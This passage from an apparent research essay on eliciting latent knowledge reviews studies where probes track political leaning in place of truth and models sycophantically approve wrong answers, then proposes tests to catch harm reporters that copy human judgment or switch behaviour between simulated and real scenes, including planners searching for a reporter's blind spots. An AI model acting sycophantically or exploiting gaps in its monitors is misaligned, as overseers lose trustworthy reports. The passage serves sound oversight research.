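Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier experiments used datasets that were too easy, because truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the examples. They built harder datasets and tested probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1, a family of language models. Most of the methods use no labels. The one most like simulator training learns from correct labels on a very easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and is then used to judge something else.

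One dataset pairs a correct solution to a school mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Canavan and colleagues gave one of the two, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to its correctness. When the feature was a statement that a character in the prompt agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The large effect of a person's stated opinion is worrying for anyone trying to avoid a human simulator.

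The result was starker on the LIAR dataset of political statements, where each statement has uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, even though its training labels were flawless. Only combinations of many probes, built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations, avoided the mistake. The same combinations failed on a dataset of rude comments, where they tended to detect toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content.

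The number-comparison probe did much better at distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, although its training data contained no commands. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, while another method reached 0.75. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, none of the other methods scored above 0.75 with either model. Developers who tested only one model might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether correct labels from an unrelated task transfer well, depending on which model they chose.

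Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident answers about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the opinions. Instead, every method was about equally confident on both, or more confident on the opinions. According to a blog version of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one method classified every liberal answer as correct. A harm reporter trained on collisions could similarly give a confident answer about whether a message is cruel, even though its labels never defined cruelty.

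Combining methods sometimes helped, but never reliably. The study did not test fine-tuning the whole model, which might do better. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures give no visible sign. A probe can give confident, consistent answers whether it tracks political leaning or truth, and a developer without true labels has only those answers to judge it by.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

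*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which describes the quality of the oversight to the model during training, reports two small experiments. In one, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on how suggestible the imagined evaluator is, measured by a number $s$:

| User's answer | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
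| Correct | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility $s$ varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. In the test, the prompt stated it as zero. The model then approved a wrong answer in 21.6% of all cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the description. About half of the proposed answers were wrong, so the second model approved nearly all of the wrong ones. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs that differed widely. In six of them the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

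The experiment is weaker evidence for ELK than it seems. Whenever $s$ is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earns more than approving it, so half of the training range rewarded honesty, and the model only had to continue that pattern in the test. Without the description, the model faced an average $s$ of exactly 1, so rejecting and approving wrong answers earned the same on average. The experimenters also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at $s=0.25$, outside the training range. That requires knowing the right answers there, which is easy for addition but impossible for a plan that nobody understands.

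The other experiment did leave the ideal evaluator out of the training data. A model was trained on political answers written from four partisan viewpoints, each with a correct description, and then asked for an unbiased answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports even-handed responses in 64.8% of cases, against 49.8% without descriptions. But the original model had scored 82.0% before this training. The descriptions seem to have preserved part of an ability the model already had, which the biased data was destroying, and a harm reporter may have no such ability to preserve.

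ARC's doubt about asking a model to answer as an evaluator that never existed applies here too. The experimenters think the model will, to some extent, answer as if such descriptions were true, but they are unsure. The risk that it won't seems greater for harm reporters, because a note that a program has checked the scene against the simulator's state is obviously false when the scene comes from a real camera. A developer could measure the note's effect by asking about real scenes with known outcomes, with and without the note.

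### A test procedure

No experiment described so far trains a reporter on simulator labels and then tests it on real footage that fools people. A developer who wants to run one can begin with inexpensive tests in software and then move on to real scenes. If the reporter already does well on new scenes from its own simulator, including scenes that mislead people, it isn't the plain human simulator, but it may still be one of four other wrong reporters. The last column in the table is for a reporter that copies human judgment except on particular tricks it has learned to recognize. "Caught" means the test exposes the reporter.

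| Test | Simulator-model reporter | Switching reporter | Incidental features | Human judgment with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with different physics | Caught where the physics matters | Passes | Usually caught | Passes if the tricks are familiar |
| New kind of deception | Passes | Passes | Caught if the feature came with the old tricks | Caught |
| Staged real cases | Caught only by causes its simulator lacks | Caught | Usually caught | Caught by new tricks |
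| Comparison with human errors | Passes | Caught on real scenes | Usually passes | Caught by new tricks |
| Removing the "simulated" signal | Passes | Caught if the signal is simple | May be caught | Passes |

The second simulator should come from a different team and use a different physics engine, or it may share the first one's textures, scripts and omissions. The difference in physics also has to affect whether harm occurs. If walls in the first simulator never break, the second should include a thief who cuts through one, which a simulator-model reporter would treat as impossible. The world model needs to have learned from unlabelled footage of the second simulator, because even a direct translator can report only what the world model has learned. A switching reporter still passes this test because both simulators look simulated. Similarly, the failure detector built by Grislain and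 colleagues worked well on a second simulator but did little better than guessing on real footage.

Testing a reporter on a new kind of deception requires care about what counts as new. Roger and colleagues tested their methods on action templates left out of training and found similar scores. This is encouraging, but the same people wrote all the templates, and the ways of rewriting a function are much alike. A harder test would train the reporter on decoys and screens and leave out every trick that replays old footage. A simulator-model reporter would still pass, since it can compute the result of any trick that follows the simulator's rules.

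The number of kinds matters more here than the number of scenes. If a reporter catches all of $n$ held-out kinds, the share of kinds that it would miss could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 26% for ten kinds and about 10% for thirty, even if each kind appears in a thousand scenes. The calculation also assumes that the held-out kinds are a random sample of those that the reporter will meet. A planner that searches for weaknesses does not sample at random.

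Staged real cases provide the most direct evidence. In the physical vault described earlier, the developer must keep the hidden scale's readings out of the world model's inputs and training targets, or the model could learn to predict the scale. Each theft needs a matching safe case with the same footage, so that a reporter can't pass by raising the alarm every time. Twenty pairs would be enough to be informative. A reporter that can't tell the scenes apart would give the theft the higher probability of harm in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. A reporter that is right in 90% of pairs would do so about 99% of the time.

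The developer can imitate superhuman tricks by choosing effects that a specialist understands and the raters do not. For example, a security engineer might corrupt the camera's memory while the raters see only a list of memory accesses. This test would catch both a reporter that copies the raters and one that applies the rules of a simulator without memory chips. But a reporter that reasons like the engineer would pass, and it could still miss an effect that no specialist knows about. The final test can't reuse cases that the developer has used to choose between reporters, such as the pair that ACE produces.

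People should rate the same staged scenes, because the pattern of a reporter's errors is a clue to how it works. Suppose the reporter is wrong on 20 of 100 scenes and people on 30. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about six scenes. If both are wrong on 18, their answers are right or wrong together in 86% of scenes, against an expected 62%. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance is

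$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.62}{1-0.62}\approx 0.63,$$

where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A high value is grounds for suspicion but not proof of copying, since some scenes are hard for everyone, as *Physion* suggests.

A low value doesn't show that the reporter is accurate, because a simulator-model reporter makes errors of its own. The developer can look for these errors by rebuilding each staged scene in the training simulator, taking the same actions and recording the label the simulator gives. If the reporter is wrong about the same scenes that the simulator labels wrongly, it is probably applying the simulator's rules.

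The remaining test asks whether the reporter treats simulated and real scenes differently. A simple classifier will probably be able to separate the two from the latent state, but this proves little, since an honest reporter may read the same latent state and ignore the difference. It is more useful to remove the difference and see whether the answers change. Roger and colleagues' concept-erasure method can be adapted for this. If $n$ is the direction from the average simulated latent state to the average real one, scaled to length 1, the developer replaces each latent state $z$ with

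$$z'=z-\langle z,n\rangle\,n .$$

If the reporter's answer about a staged theft changes from "safe" to "stolen" after this step, the reporter was probably switching. The change can also mean that the step damaged information about the diamond. Applying the step to ordinary real scenes, where the answers should stay the same, helps to separate these explanations. If the answer about the staged theft doesn't change, the reporter may still be switching on a more complicated signal, since the formula removes only one direction.

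All these tests use scenes chosen in advance. Roger and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their benchmark, where no AI system tried to evade the detectors. In the held-out simulator, where true labels are readily available, a developer can also let a planner search for plans that the reporter labels safe. The share of those plans that end in theft is a better guide than average accuracy to how useful the reporter is for planning. If the share rises as the search gets longer, the planner is finding the reporter's mistakes, and a longer search in the real vault will probably find more of them.
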